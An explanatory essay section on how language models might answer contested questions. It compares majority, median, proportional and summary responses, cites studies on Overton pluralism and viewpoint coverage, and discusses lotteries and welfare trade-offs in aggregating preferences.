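The most popular answer agrees with more users than any other single answer, but 60% of people reject it. An option with more than half of the support is both the most popular answer and the median, so the choice between the two matters only when no option has a majority.

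The median view is closest to people's views on average, even though the fewest people hold it. Like the plan to keep half a hospital, it may satisfy neither camp.

An answer sampled in proportion to public opinion agrees with fewer users than the most popular answer does, and is further from their views than the median answer. Its advantage appears only when someone looks at many replies together.

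A summary of the three views lets users compare the arguments for each, but without percentages from a real poll it can make a fringe view look as common as the others. A reply that lists only percentages omits the arguments, and popularity is a weak reason to adopt a moral position. A reply with both is the most informative of the five, but it is also the longest and does not tell a user what to do.

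### Several views in one response

Standard training may already push models toward summaries. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) compared a base model, Llama 2 7B, with the version trained for conversation. They asked both models yes/no questions on controversial topics, collected five responses to each, and had GPT-4 classify the responses as "yes", "no", "both" or "other".

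The base model mostly gave one side or the other. The conversational model was much more likely to present both, and its five responses were more alike and about eleven times as long. Information that only the base model mentioned was usually unhelpful. Lake and colleagues conclude that training had moved the model from distributional toward Overton pluralism, and that much of the apparent loss of diversity came from removing poor responses and combining the useful content of several into one.

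This complicates the evidence that training makes models favor one answer. A multiple-choice test doesn't let a model answer "both", so a model that would give a balanced reply in conversation can look one-sided when it has to choose a letter. But the study used small, old models, and presenting two sides is not the same as covering the range of opinion.

A newer study, *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), found that this coverage was poor. The researchers asked 1,208 Americans for their views on a total of 60 questions. Participants also voted on one another's statements and rated how well responses from eight models represented their perspective. The researchers used the votes to group people by viewpoint, and counted a viewpoint as covered if its holders rated the response at least 4 out of 5 on average.

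On average, the models covered 39% of the viewpoints on a question. Weighting the viewpoints by how many people held them raised the average to 48%. Responses that satisfied only the largest group on each question would have scored 52% on the weighted measure, and seven of the eight models scored lower. Even the best of the eight models' responses for each viewpoint would have covered only 69% of viewpoints.

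The two scores can differ widely on a single question. People had six distinct views on gun control, and 61% of people wanted stricter laws to reduce violence. A response that covered this view and a mixed position held by 5% would score 33% if each view counted equally, but 66% if views were weighted by how many people held them. A model can therefore do well on the weighted score while omitting most of the minority positions.

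Covering more viewpoints is also different from seeming neutral. On the 15 questions that allowed the comparison, Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that models with better coverage tended to seem more politically slanted to other raters. This is weak evidence of a trade-off, because the correlation was only moderate (−0.41) and involved seven models. But a bland centrist reply can avoid offending either party without representing anyone's position.

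### Matching the answer to the use

The case for proportional answers is strongest in simulation, where each answer stands for one member of the public and nobody relies on it for guidance. Sorensen and colleagues give piloting surveys and modeling populations as examples. A researcher testing a questionnaire needs about 30% of the simulated respondents to give an answer that 30% of people would give, and a model that always gave the majority answer would be useless for this.

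When a user wants information, the best reply is the correct answer, if the question has one. If the user asks about public opinion, the best reply is a breakdown from a real survey, with the survey's date and the population it covered.

When a user asks for advice on a contested question, it is usually best for the model to summarize the reasonable views that bear on the user's situation. Someone deciding whether to care for a parent at home gains little from learning that 62% of people would do so, but much more from hearing why people in similar circumstances made different choices. Sampling is particularly unsuitable for advice, because two people with the same problem could receive opposite recommendations by chance.

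A summary of views does not settle a decision. Wu and Bodhwani note that combining preferences into one answer can be useful when a system must choose an action. A model that moderates a forum, for example, must either keep or remove each post. Sampling would treat identical posts differently, so a consistent rule that most members support is better. The median is a reasonable choice when the options have an order and people are less satisfied the further the outcome is from their preference.

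The case for a lottery is stronger when the same minority would otherwise lose every time. Saunders restricts the case mainly to such minorities, and to conflicts of interest in which no option is terrible. If majorities change from issue to issue, everyone wins sometimes under majority rule.

Taking turns can be fairer than a lottery. Suppose a quarter of a town cares most about beauty and the rest about cost, and the town makes four planning decisions. A lottery has a 32% chance of giving the smaller group none of them, while taking turns can guarantee it one. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (2024) proposes a version of this in which an AI system reflects different people's values at different times.

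Another kind of lottery uses chance only when majority voting produces no clear winner. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) recommends this method for language models. On a 70/30 question, it always chooses the majority's answer. But suppose three equal groups rank three plans A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A, so every plan loses to another. As *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* explains, a maximal lottery then divides the probability among the competing options, so each plan here has a one-third chance. This method avoids an arbitrary choice among the plans, but a group that is always in a 30% minority never gets the answer it prefers.

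Neither majority voting nor lotteries measure how much people care. If a plan benefits 90 people by 1 unit each and harms 10 others by 20 units each, its total effect is −110, but it wins a majority vote and has a 90% chance of winning a proportional lottery. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, such a lottery can lose almost all of the benefit of the best choice. They found no such extreme conflicts in data on kidney allocation, food donations, self-driving car dilemmas or language model responses, where the losses were limited.

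Still, in the data on language model responses from 2,387 people, the lottery and maximizing the total benefit each left some people worse off than a random choice between responses would have. Wojtowicz and colleagues propose maximizing the total while guaranteeing each person a minimum. This protected the people who would have lost most, but the average benefit fell as the minimum rose. For decisions with serious consequences, a developer therefore needs to know how much each outcome would help or harm people, which a survey of their preferred options does not measure.
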